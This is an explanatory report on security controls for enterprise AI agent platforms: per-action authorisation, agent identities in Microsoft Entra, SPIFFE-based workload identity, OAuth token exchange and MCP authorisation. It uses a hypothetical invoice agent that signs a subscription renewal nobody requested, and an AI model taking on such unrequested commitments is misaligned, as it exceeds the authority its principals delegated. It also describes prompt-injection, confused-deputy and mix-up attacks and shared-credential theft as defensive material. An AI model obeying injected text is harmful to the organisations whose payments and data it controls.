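# Trust controls for enterprise AI agents: security, identity, observability and content filtering

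## What an agent platform is and what its controls must guarantee

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other systems to reach a goal. For example, an agent that handles invoices may read an email, look up a purchase order and send a payment. Companies build, run and manage agents on agent platforms, which Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Salesforce, OpenAI and others sell. The vendors promise that agents on their platforms will be identifiable, limited, filtered, recorded and stoppable. Most of the controls behind those promises, such as accounts, permissions, network boundaries and logs, existed before AI agents.

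The term "agent" still lacks a settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a workable one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued on 8 January. It defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion distinguishes an agent from a payroll script, which also changes records but follows steps its developer chose in advance.

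### From request to changed record

Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (9 April 2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The environment is where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person.

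OpenAI's *Function calling*, an undated developer page whose examples use the GPT-6 Astra model, breaks one turn of that loop into five steps. For an invoice, the steps are roughly as follows. The harness sends the model the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as a payment function with a vendor and an amount. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced output. Application code then executes the call, presenting a credential to the payment system, which changes its record. Finally, the harness returns the result to the model, which either replies to the employee or issues another call.

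Ordinary software can still refuse a model's request before executing it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make this moment their unit of analysis in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September review. They argue that a system should decide on each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. The system can make this decision at a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that can inspect, allow, change or refuse each call. Traffic through this point is growing. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol, and a study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

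The platform also needs to monitor what tools return, because that output enters the model's context as text and the model may treat some of it as an instruction.

### A valid credential and an unauthorised contract

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent pay invoices from approved vendors. The agent notices that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would delay invoice processing, so it tries to pay for a renewal. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, the payment would pass the payment system's checks, even though a renewal is a contract and nobody asked the agent to sign one.

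In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would recognise a renewal as a new commitment and escalate it. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and carry on.

The credential in this story is genuine throughout, but authentication only establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that party may do this particular thing, on this person's behalf, now. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) states that authentication and delegation (passing part of a person's or system's authority to an agent) may be necessary for authorisation, but neither is logically sufficient to show that anyone authorised a specific request.

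Part of the problem is that agents' credentials often define permitted actions too coarsely. Agents commonly present an access token, a time-limited credential stating who may use which resource, and for what. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a March paper on the web's usual framework for issuing such tokens, gives the example of a token that lets an agent call a transfer function but cannot specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. The receiving server cannot distinguish between actions within the token's scope. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows concrete values in the token, but each call then needs its own grant, so the user is back to confirming every step. Linking the token to a task does not solve the problem either. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an October paper, compares four authorisation set-ups in a testbed. The broadest uses a properly signed token linked to the task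 but sets no limit on action or resource.

Finer tokens would catch a wrong payee or amount, but they might not catch the renewal, where both are acceptable. *Bounded Agents* (2026), an August proposal for limits that span a whole session, acknowledges the general point that its model bounds the authority an agent can use, not "whether a single authorized action is the right one". So someone at the company has to decide beforehand that renewals count as new commitments, and write that down in a form software can check. OpenAI's remedy takes this approach by confining the agent's authority to the task and requiring an independent approval for anything that creates a commitment.

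### How agents go wrong

The renewal involves no attacker, which makes it only one of several kinds of failure.

- Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction, such as a line in an invoice that tells it to change the payee's bank details.
- Excessive permissions give an agent access that its task does not need, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything within the entitlements they grant it.
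- Honest error is the renewal case: the agent misjudges what its principal wants and acts on the misjudgement.
- A compromised tool can run malicious code and also inject instructions, since its output goes straight into the model's context.
- Data disclosure occurs when an agent carries protected information across a boundary that the organisation meant to hold, often with no way to undo it.

NIST distinguishes between harm caused by uncompromised models and harm caused by attackers. The distinction matters in practice because the invoice agent's files contain no malicious text, so a filter that looks for it will find nothing.

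### Six trust properties

Surapani and colleagues say that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. Based on a narrative review of 89 sources, they judge that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements from end to end. This is an expert reading of the literature, not a survey of deployments, but it is a reason to divide vendors' promises into trust properties, which are statements about a platform that someone can check.

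| Trust property | What must hold | An observation that shows it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every action leads back to a particular agent and to the person or organisation whose authority it used | The payment system shows only a shared service account, and nobody can tell which agent paid or for whom |
| Least privilege | The agent holds only the access that its current task needs | The invoice agent's credential also opens payroll records |
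| Containment | Limits outside the agent bound the harm when it errs or an attacker steers it | An agent that reads a planted instruction manages to send a file to an unapproved address |
| Content screening | Filters inspect text wherever it enters or leaves the model, and the platform acts on what they detect | A tool result containing a known attack reaches the model without passing any filter |
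| Auditability | An investigator can reconstruct what the agent attempted, what the policy decided and what changed | A completed payment has no matching record, or the agent's own account can edit the record |
| Revocability | The organisation can stop the agent and withdraw its authority | An administrator disables the agent, and a token it obtained earlier still works |

One such observation refutes the property for the configuration in question. A clean test supports it only for the cases that the testers tried.

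Least privilege is the oldest of the six. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) credits its formal statement to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. It is awkward to apply to agents because the permissions they need change from step to step. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions for a single task and withdrawing them immediately afterwards, but notes that this fits poorly with recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

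Containment starts from the assumption that the agent will at some point misuse access it legitimately holds. OpenAI's guide proposes measuring the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is made. Its example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if each reply needs approval before it is sent, the sensitive records the agent has already read could still leave by another permitted route. The Frontier Model Forum warns that combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally is especially dangerous, and describes a proposal that no agent should have all three at once.

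Unlike the other controls, content screening is expected to make some mistakes, so a single missed attack is weak evidence that it has failed. An uninspected path, or a miss rate well above what the vendor states, is much stronger evidence. Revocability involves two separate operations, stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials, and doing one may leave the other undone.

The properties also differ in what they can prevent. Even if a platform fully satisfies attribution, content screening, auditability and revocability, the invoice agent could still renew the subscription. The company would have a detailed record of how it became bound by the contract, but only least privilege and containment can stop the agent from acting on its inference and making the payment.

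### Enforcement and advice

A deterministic control, such as a payment threshold or a list of network addresses that an agent may reach, gives the same verdict on the same input. A content filter built on a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, is probabilistic because its verdict can be wrong. Controls also differ in whether they block an action (enforcing) or only warn or recommend (advisory). A probabilistic control can be enforcing, as when a classifier blocks messages, and a deterministic control can be advisory, as when a fixed rule only raises an alert.

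Instructions to the model guide its behaviour but do not enforce limits on it, however strict the wording. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, an undated post summarising the company's 2026 response to NIST, argues that a language model cannot reliably enforce access boundaries on itself. AWS therefore wants a "security box": deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning, through which every interaction with the outside world must pass. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance written by people at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which states that "The model is never the control". An AWS study based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations warns that agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise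 security governance*).

All of this evidence comes at least partly from a company that sells such a product, AgentCore, and the interviews with executives record only opinions. The argument still holds, because injected text can change what a model does but not what a rule returns when the rule runs in a separate service that never consults the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* also places decisions about an agent's permissions outside the agent.

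However, a deterministic control can be consistently wrong. A payment threshold, for example, would approve the subscription renewal on every attempt. AWS's claim that manipulation of the model cannot bypass external controls is true of actions the rules forbid, but an agent can still do harm with actions the rules allow. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and recommends classifiers as a complement. But OpenAI's guide sensibly says that an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

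Human approval spans these categories because software can make an agent wait for approval, but the reviewer's decision may be no better than a classifier's. AWS warns that too many requests lead people to approve reflexively and shift liability onto reviewers "who have been placed in a position to fail".

### Who is responsible for which control

Responsibility depends first on who runs the agent. Under OpenAI's guide, a company that runs the agent on its own infrastructure is responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. When a vendor runs the platform and the harness, the vendor takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure, service security and keeping customers separate from one another. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, describes vendor-run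 agents that can run in the cloud, work on schedules and act in a company's connected applications.

Either way, the customer decides who may invoke the agent, which data and applications it may use, how much authority it gets and when a person must approve its actions. If the platform stores credentials, the vendor must protect them and enforce the access controls it provides, while the customer must configure and check those controls. OpenAI warns that a connector on the customer's own network remains the customer's responsibility even when an agent in the vendor's cloud sends the request.

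Microsoft divides duties in a similar way in an undated page on shared responsibility, with the customer's share growing as it moves from finished applications to managed platforms to rented infrastructure. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished applications, which reduces their burden but also favours its own Copilot products.

Industry bodies have tried to divide responsibility more finely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a catalogue that divides 247 control objectives among five supply-chain roles. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) holds four parties accountable in an example where a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's filters and exposes personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the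 platform provider for the isolation that limits the spread. The application developer is responsible for the filters and data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access.

CoSAI sometimes holds one party accountable for a control and gives the work to another. It holds the customer accountable for identity and access management, which the platform provider carries out, and the model provider accountable for content filtering, which the customer carries out. As agents become more autonomous, CoSAI shifts accountability towards the application developer once an agent carries out plans that people approve, and partly to the agent platform's provider once the agent acts alone within its domain.

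CoSAI's principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. But its matrix marks the customer's role on an agentic platform as "shared" in four of five layers, so a customer who wants one party accountable for each control will have to rely on the contract to name it. For the invoice agent, that means confirming that the vendor's approval step cannot be skipped and that someone at the company has turned it on for renewals.

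Outsiders may not care how the two parties divided the work. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. That dispute was about what a chatbot told a customer, and a contract that an agent enters into could raise harder questions. But OpenAI's guide also says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome.

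## How an agent gets an identity

The quickest way to connect an invoice agent to a payment system is to give it an existing account, such as a service account shared by several programs or the login of someone in accounts payable. Either will work, but the payment system's logs will no longer reliably show who made a payment. If five programs share a service account, the system logs the same name for all of them, and an investigator needs other evidence to tell which one made a bad payment. If the agent uses an employee's login, the logs name the employee for payments the agent made. The agent also gets all of the employee's permissions, and the company can't cut it off without locking out the employee.

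An agent identity is an account or identifier that belongs to the agent itself. It lets the company separately log the agent's activity, limit its permissions and switch off its account. Microsoft recommends one identity for each logical agent by default.

### The objects in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory and sign-in service that gives each customer organisation its own area, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. Judging by the heading of Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), Entra Agent ID was generally available by 1 May 2026, though some governance features are still in preview. Most of Microsoft's other pages on the product are undated, and their details change often.

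An administrator or developer starts with an agent identity blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a "Sales Assistant Agent" to separate teams, such as those for North America, South America and small businesses. Each deployment gets its own agent identity from the same blueprint. The blueprint records the publisher, the available roles and the permissions its agents share.

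The blueprint also holds the credentials. These can be a certificate, a client secret (in effect a password for software) or a federated credential, which replaces a stored secret with a token from another trusted system. According to Microsoft, the blueprint itself can only create and remove agent identities. Semperis, an identity security company that tested the product during its preview, found that every blueprint received this power by default and that nobody could revoke it.

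The agent identity is a special kind of service principal, Entra's term for an account that software uses. It has an identifier, a display name and usually a sponsor, and it works in only one tenant. It has no password or certificate of its own, although Microsoft loosely writes on one page that each agent has its own "credentials". Microsoft blocks some permissions for agent identities. For example, an administrator who tries to give one the right to manage other applications gets an error.

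Some systems, such as mailboxes and chat, accept only user accounts. For these, an administrator can add an agent's user account, which Entra links permanently to a single agent identity. Nobody can sign in to the account interactively or reset its password, because it authenticates through the agent identity. Microsoft says these accounts cannot hold privileged administrator roles, but Semperis reports that what it observed did not fully match this.

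The user account also partly brings back the borrowed-login problem. According to Microsoft's FAQ, audit logs show the actions of such accounts as user actions, so an investigator has to look up the account's identifier to learn that it belongs to an agent. Unlike a borrowed login, the account belongs only to the agent, so the lookup identifies which agent acted. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also points to a field in the log entry that marks agent involvement.

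### How the agent obtains a token

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes the exchange for an agent that works without a signed-in person. For the invoice agent, the exchange works as follows.

1. The software that holds the blueprint's credential presents it to Entra and names the agent identity it wants to act as. Entra returns an exchange token, whose only use is in the next request.
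2. The software makes a second request as the invoice agent. It presents the exchange token and names the resource it wants to reach, here the payment system.
3. Entra checks that the exchange token belongs to the invoice agent's parent blueprint. It then issues an access token for the payment system, with the agent identity as its subject.

The payment system therefore receives a token that identifies the invoice agent, not the blueprint. Each access token has one subject and one audience, the resource it is meant for, so the agent typically needs another token to read purchase orders. To act as an agent's user account, the agent identity obtains a token for that account through one more exchange. When an agent works for a signed-in person, the token names the person as the subject and the agent as the actor.

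Microsoft prefers a managed identity as the blueprint's credential, because its cloud service, Azure, then stores and rotates the underlying secret automatically. Microsoft warns against client secrets in production, but Entra still accepts them.

### One credential, many agents

Each agent identity has exactly one parent blueprint, which can act as any of the agents made from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (11 June 2026) explains that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore reach all of its agent identities, in any tenant. A software vendor can publish a blueprint to many customers, so a breach at the vendor could expose agents at all of them. Datadog notes that ordinary third-party applications carry the same risk, and links it to incidents like the breach of Microsoft's corporate email by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

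An attacker who controls the account of a blueprint's owner does not need to steal an existing credential, because owners can manage the blueprint's credentials. Microsoft allows guest users and other software accounts to be owners. Owners' accounts therefore need at least as much protection as the most powerful agent under the blueprint.

Sharing a credential also weakens attribution. In the first step of the exchange, the holder of the credential chooses which agent to act as. The sign-in log records that choice, but it doesn't prove which program made the request. An attacker who compromises a harmless meeting-notes agent could request a token as the invoice agent, if the two share a blueprint and the attacker can use the blueprint's credential. The payment system would then log the invoice agent's name. Distinct identities under one blueprint help sort honest activity, but after a theft,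 a logged identity shows only that someone used the shared credential.

An administrator can also grant a permission to the blueprint and have all its agents inherit it, including any created later. Microsoft recommends giving the blueprint only the minimum permissions that all its agents share, and granting any others to individual agent identities. Only the invoice agent would then have permission to make payments. This limits what an agent can do if it goes wrong, but someone who steals the blueprint's credential can still make payments by acting as the invoice agent.

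A company can limit the damage from theft by using more blueprints. Microsoft defines a trust boundary as a risk surface within which one compromise is assumed to affect everything. It requires separate blueprints for agents that cross such boundaries because different teams run them or because they use separate runtimes or secrets. Microsoft also says a company does not need another blueprint merely to block one agent or separate its log entries. That is true in normal operation, but an agent that can move money should have its own blueprint so that its safety does not depend on the security of less important agents.

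In an emergency, disabling the shared parent blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating, which is much faster than finding them one by one. But if the blueprint serves several tenants, disabling it everywhere can also break other organisations' agents.

### How Conditional Access decides

Conditional Access is the Entra policy engine that decides whether to issue a token. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes the engine's policies as if-then rules. Entra evaluates these rules each time an agent requests an access token, typically when the old one expires or after a critical event.

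A company can use attributes to choose which agents a rule covers. It defines attributes such as "DataSensitivity", assigns values to its agents, and writes a rule that blocks every agent marked "Confidential" from certain resources. The rule automatically covers agents that are marked "Confidential" later, but it doesn't cover unlabelled agents.

The other method is to target a blueprint, which covers all its present and future agents. If an administrator exempts a blueprint from a block, every agent later created from it is also exempt, even if no one has reviewed that agent.

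For agents that act on their own, Microsoft recommends blocking all agent identities and then exempting approved agents or blueprints. If someone forgets to exempt an agent, it will fail and people will notice, whereas they might not notice an agent that had access by mistake. Microsoft advises running the policy in report-only mode first, which logs what the policy would have blocked but blocks nothing until someone turns on enforcement.

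A person who fails a check can often fix the problem, for example by approving a second sign-in step on a phone. An agent using its own identity can't, so the only available control is to block it. A policy may also depend on whether Microsoft's detection service flags the agent as at risk. The rule is deterministic, but the flag can be wrong.

Which access policy applies to an agent depends on the subject of its token. A policy that targets the invoice agent's identity applies when the agent acts as itself. It does not apply when the agent acts on behalf of an employee, because the employee is then the subject and the company has to target users instead. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft added explicit clarifications about this. A policy on the blueprint also does not cover the agent's user account,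 which needs a separate policy for "all agents acting as users". An administrator who wrote a single policy for "the agent" could easily cover only one of the three ways it gets access.

Conditional Access also protects only resources that rely on Entra for sign-in. An agent that calls a payment service with an API key, a fixed string that the service accepts as proof of access, bypasses the policies. Companies need extra licences to use Conditional Access for agents, either Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 combined with an Entra or Microsoft 365 plan.

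### Identities from other issuers

Amazon, through AgentCore Identity, Google and Okta all offer identity services for agents. One company can host an agent while another issues its identity. Microsoft says that agents built on Amazon Bedrock or n8n, a workflow automation tool, can receive an Entra identity through a helper program that runs beside the agent or through federation with the other platform. Buyers can compare these services by asking who issues the identity, what proves it, how long it lasts and how the company retires it.

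Engineers had to answer the same questions for ordinary software before agents arrived. They call this workload identity, where a workload is software that runs for a specific purpose. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed standard for it. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

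*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to agents. The six authors come from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They argue that an agent is a workload and mostly needs existing standards, properly combined. One of them makes the same argument in IDPro's *Assembly Required*.

The draft arranges the parts in layers, each relying on those below.

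- The identifier is a unique name for the agent within a trust domain, such as a company. It stays the same for the life of the workload identity.
- The credential ties that name to a cryptographic key, so that a program can prove the name is its own. It should be short-lived and must have an expiry time.
- Provisioning supplies and renews credentials while the agent runs. Before issuing one, the system can check where the agent is running, whether its software is intact and what the hardware reports.
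- Authentication is the agent's proof of identity to a tool or model.
- Authorisation decides what the authenticated agent may reach.

Above these come monitoring, policy and compliance, which depend on all the rest.

A gateway between an agent and its tools makes authentication harder. Two programs can prove their identities to each other when they open an encrypted connection, but a gateway ends that connection and opens a new one, so the tool no longer has direct proof of who is calling. The draft therefore has the agent sign the message itself, using its private key to produce a proof tied to that particular request. The tool can check this proof however many intermediaries the request has crossed. Because a signed message can be copied and sent again, the proofs need to expire quickly and be checked for reuse.

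The draft calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". These keys work for anyone who holds them and don't identify which agent is using them. They also tend to last a long time and are hard to replace. A company that gives its agents API keys therefore recreates the shared service account and bypasses controls such as Conditional Access. The draft also rejects static, long-lived client secrets for obtaining tokens, so an Entra blueprint that uses one doesn't follow this advice, even though Microsoft's product allows it.

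| Question | Entra Agent ID | SPIFFE, as the draft applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the identity? | Entra, at the request of a blueprint | A provisioning service in the organisation's trust domain |
| What proves it? | The blueprint's credential, which Entra exchanges for a token naming the agent | A credential issued to the workload itself, usually tied to its own key |
| How long does it last? | The identity lasts until someone disables or deletes it, while access tokens expire | The identifier lasts as long as the workload identity, while credentials expire quickly |
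| How does the company retire it? | It disables or deletes the agent identity or its blueprint | It stops renewing the credential |

With SPIFFE, an attacker who steals one agent's key can pose only as that agent, and only until the credential expires. That is an advantage over a shared blueprint credential. But the provisioning service can issue credentials for every agent in the domain, so it becomes the most dangerous point of attack.

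WIMSE has adopted the draft under the new name draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the IETF's status page, last updated on 9 September 2026. The details above are from the July text, the last under the old name, and the working group may revise them. Several of the specifications the draft builds on were also unfinished in June, when the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven active working-group drafts, including those for identifiers, credentials and signed requests. A vendor that claims to follow this work should therefore say which version it has implemented.

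Platforms that run many agents for each customer also face the problem of registering every agent with every outside service. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from Anthropic, proposes that the platform sign a statement of each agent's identity, using a separate issuer for each customer. An outside service then decides once whether to trust that issuer, instead of registering every agent. The draft also forbids reusing an old agent's identifier for a new one, so that old log entries don't point to the wrong agent.

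### Inventory, owners and retirement

A company can only manage the identities it knows about, and agent identities enter an Entra tenant by many routes. Developers create them through APIs, employees add them by consenting to outside products, and Microsoft's platforms create them automatically. Creating the first agent in a project on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, also creates a default blueprint. Entra Diff records a tenant setting that lets any user create a blueprint when it is on.

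Some agents that companies built in earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry run as ordinary service principals, so they don't appear in a list of agent identities. Microsoft began offering self-service migration for Copilot Studio agents on 24 August 2026 and started automatic migration in September. It is also moving its agent registries into Agent 365, which it presents as a single place to find all of a company's agents.

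Entra divides responsibility for each identity between two main roles. An owner is a technical administrator who can change settings and credentials, while a sponsor is accountable for the agent's business purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity or blueprint, but owners are optional. A sponsor can disable an agent but not re-enable it, according to documentation changes that Entra Diff records. This is sensible because a worried sponsor can stop the invoice agent at once, but restarting it requires a technical administrator.

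The sponsor can be a group, and every member then has a sponsor's rights. This keeps an agent from losing its only sponsor when someone resigns, but an investigator may then be able to trace a bad payment only to a team of 40 people. Microsoft offers workflows that transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, which makes it practical to name individuals.

Microsoft's inactivity policy, still in preview, notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators have to enable the policy, and they should name fallback recipients for the warnings, since an agent may have no owner. The policy finds only idle agents, so a sponsor has to notice an agent that still runs every night for a project that ended in spring. Microsoft's lifecycle policies, also in preview, can prompt for periodic confirmation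 that an agent is still needed.

When a company deletes an agent identity, any linked user account stays in the tenant. The account can no longer authenticate, but Entra does not show it as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand.

### What identity cannot show

Suppose the invoice agent has its own blueprint, a managed identity as its credential, a named sponsor and an exemption that someone reviewed. If it then follows a prompt injection hidden in an invoice, Entra still issues the token correctly, and the payment system still identifies the agent correctly.

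Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot trick it into revealing them. This prevents theft but not misuse, because the harness can still present those credentials for a tool call that the injected text prompted. Checking the software and its environment before issuing a credential does not prevent misuse either, because a prompt injection leaves both unchanged.

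An agent can also take an unwanted action when its instructions are sound, as with the subscription renewal. The draft describes an agent's task as a "mission", usually in natural language, which someone or something has to translate into specific permissions before the agent requests access. It doesn't cover how to do that translation. With a verified identity, the company can tell which agent signed the renewal and who its sponsor is, but whether "keep the invoices moving" included permission to sign a contract depends on what authority a person gave the agent, and in what form.

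## How a person's authority reaches an agent and its tools

Companies usually pass a person's authority to an agent through OAuth, which lets a program act for someone at another service without receiving that person's password. OAuth defines four roles. A resource owner grants access, a client requests it, an authorisation server issues the access token, and a resource server holds the data or function and checks the token on each request. In the invoice example, the resource owner is an employee, say Maria in accounts payable, and the agent's harness is a client. The company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in, runs the authorisation server. The resource server is a payment server that offers the agent a payment tool.

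The term "resource owner" doesn't fit Maria well, because the money belongs to the company. She can pass on only the authority the company gave her, and the company may want to decide whether she can pass it on.

### One payment, two tokens

Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay invoice 1182. Her sign-in token may allow more than this payment needs, so the harness can trade it for a narrower one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the standard way to do this. The request could go as follows.

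1. Maria signs in through her browser and approves the access. The chat application she uses obtains an access token for the agent's service and sends it along with her request.
2. The harness sends two tokens to the authorisation server: Maria's, as the subject token, and one that proves the agent's own identity, as the actor token. It asks for a token that works only at the payment server and only for creating payments.
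3. The authorisation server validates both tokens, checks its policy and issues the new token.
4. The harness attaches the new token to the tool call. The payment server checks who issued it, whether it was meant for this server, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the call.

The table shows sample values for both tokens.

| Field | Meaning | Token from sign-in | Token after exchange |
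|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Who issued the token | company-login | company-login |
| `sub` (subject) | Whose authority it carries | maria | maria |
| `act` (actor) | Who is using that authority | none | invoice-agent |
| `aud` (audience) | Where it works | invoice-agent-service | payment-server |
| `scope` | What it allows | invoices:read payments:create | payments:create |
| `exp` (expiry) | When it stops working | 10:30 | 09:31 |

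The second token lasts one minute, as in the standard's example. Both are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. But a thief who copied the second could not use it to read invoices, and would have at most a minute to make a payment.

The exchange does not automatically narrow the token's scope. Jones and colleagues leave that to each authorisation server's policy. A harness can also request one token for several servers, and every scope then applies at all of them. A token for the payment and payroll servers that allows reading and creating records would let the agent create records in payroll, even if it only needed to read there. The standard also lets an authorisation server skip checking which program is requesting the exchange. If it does, anyone who steals Maria's first token can exchange it for others.

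Neither token mentions invoice 1182, so the subscription renewal would still pass every check in step 4.

### Acting for Maria or for itself

The actor field determines whether the payment server can tell Maria from her agent. With delegation, the token names Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Maria. If the exchange in step 2 omits the actor token, it can't express delegation. The payment would still go through, but the log would name Maria, as it would with a borrowed login.

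An agent can also act on its own authority. A nightly job that matches invoices to purchase orders has no signed-in user, so its token has the agent as the subject and no actor. This is reasonable when the work belongs to the company rather than to any one employee. It becomes risky when people can give the agent instructions, because the token doesn't show who gave them.

Suppose an agent can read every invoice on its own authority, including those for a confidential acquisition, and an intern asks it to summarise this month's legal bills. The invoice store receives a valid token from an agent with permission to read the bills, so it returns them. The agent has become a confused deputy, a privileged service tricked into using its rights for someone else, though the intern may not have meant to trick it. A delegated token would name the intern as the subject, so the store could refuse the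 request, provided it checks the intern's permissions as well as the token's scope.

Delegation helps much less against prompt injection, because the resulting tool call uses authority that Maria really did delegate.

OAuth connections can create confused deputies. The Model Context Protocol project's undated security guidance describes a case in which an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, connects them to an outside service such as a payment provider. The server uses the same client identifier with the provider for every agent. When Maria first approves access, the provider stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker then registers their own client with the MCP server and sends Maria a link. If she clicks it, the provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server then sends an authorisation code, which a client can trade for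 a token, to the attacker's address. The attacker can now use the provider as Maria, although she approved only the first client. To prevent this, the guidance requires such servers to get the user's consent separately for each client, on a page that names the client, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the code.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July, makes authorisation optional for MCP implementations. That specification was still the latest listed on the Model Context Protocol blog as of 23 November. Servers that agents reach over the web "should" follow the authorisation rules, which is a strong recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. Servers that run as a local process on the user's machine should not follow them, and should instead take credentials from their environment,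 such as a configuration setting. A buyer who knows that a product supports MCP therefore still doesn't know whether its tools require a token.

Many of the rules are mandatory for developers who adopt them. An MCP server must publish resource metadata, a short document that lists its authorisation servers. When a harness calls the payment server without a token, the server rejects the call and points the harness to this document. The harness can then find the right authorisation server, open Maria's browser for approval and repeat the call with a token, so nobody has to configure the connection in advance.

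The harness must name the server it will use both when it asks for Maria's approval and when it collects the token. The server must then reject any token that was not issued for it. A token for a calendar server therefore won't work at the payment server, even if the same company runs both. However, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), naming the server binds the token to it only when the authorisation server, a third party, supports that feature.

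An agent that uses many tools may deal with many authorisation servers, and one of them could be malicious. In a mix-up attack, that server tries to make the harness send it a code or token issued by an honest one. The Model Context Protocol specification defends against this with an issuer check. Before opening the browser, the harness records which authorisation server it expects to hear from, then compares that name with the one in the response. If they differ, it must not send the code anywhere. But the specification says only that authorisation servers "should" include their name. If a server omits its name and has never advertised that it includes it, the harness carries on without the check. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make the name mandatory. The protocol's list of changes for July adds a related rule that a client must never reuse credentials from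 one authorisation server with another.

An MCP server must also not pass on the token it receives. If the payment server needs to call a bank, it must get a separate token from the bank's authorisation server. Otherwise the bank's log could show the wrong party as the source of the request, and a thief with a stolen token could use the payment server as a relay. Because the bank's token is separate, it may contain no information about Maria or the agent unless the payment server and the bank arrange to pass that information along.

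Another rule works against least privilege. If a token lacks a permission that a call needs, the server should refuse the call and identify the missing permission. The harness should then request a token that combines this permission with every permission it has already requested, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent that reads invoices in the morning could by the afternoon hold a token that also lets it create payments and edit vendors' details. This saves Maria from approving the same things repeatedly, but the longer the agent works, the more damage a stolen token or a planted instruction can do. A company that wants narrow tokens has to set that policy at the authorisation server.

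### Letting the employer decide

Under the standard MCP flow, each employee approves each server separately. That suits people deciding what can access their own data, but in a company it makes access depend on what each employee happened to approve. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that the Model Context Protocol project declared stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. An administrator might enable the payment server for everyone in accounts payable. When Maria signs in, her client obtains a signed statement from the identity provider, known as an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant or ID-JAG. The client exchanges this statement for an access token at the payment server's authorisation server. Maria sees no consent screen, and a colleague in marketing can't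 access the payment server.

Atlassian, which supports the extension in its own MCP server, explains that each ID-JAG is for one specific authorisation server, and that this server, not the identity provider, still controls access tokens. The payment service can therefore issue a narrower token than the company would allow, or none.

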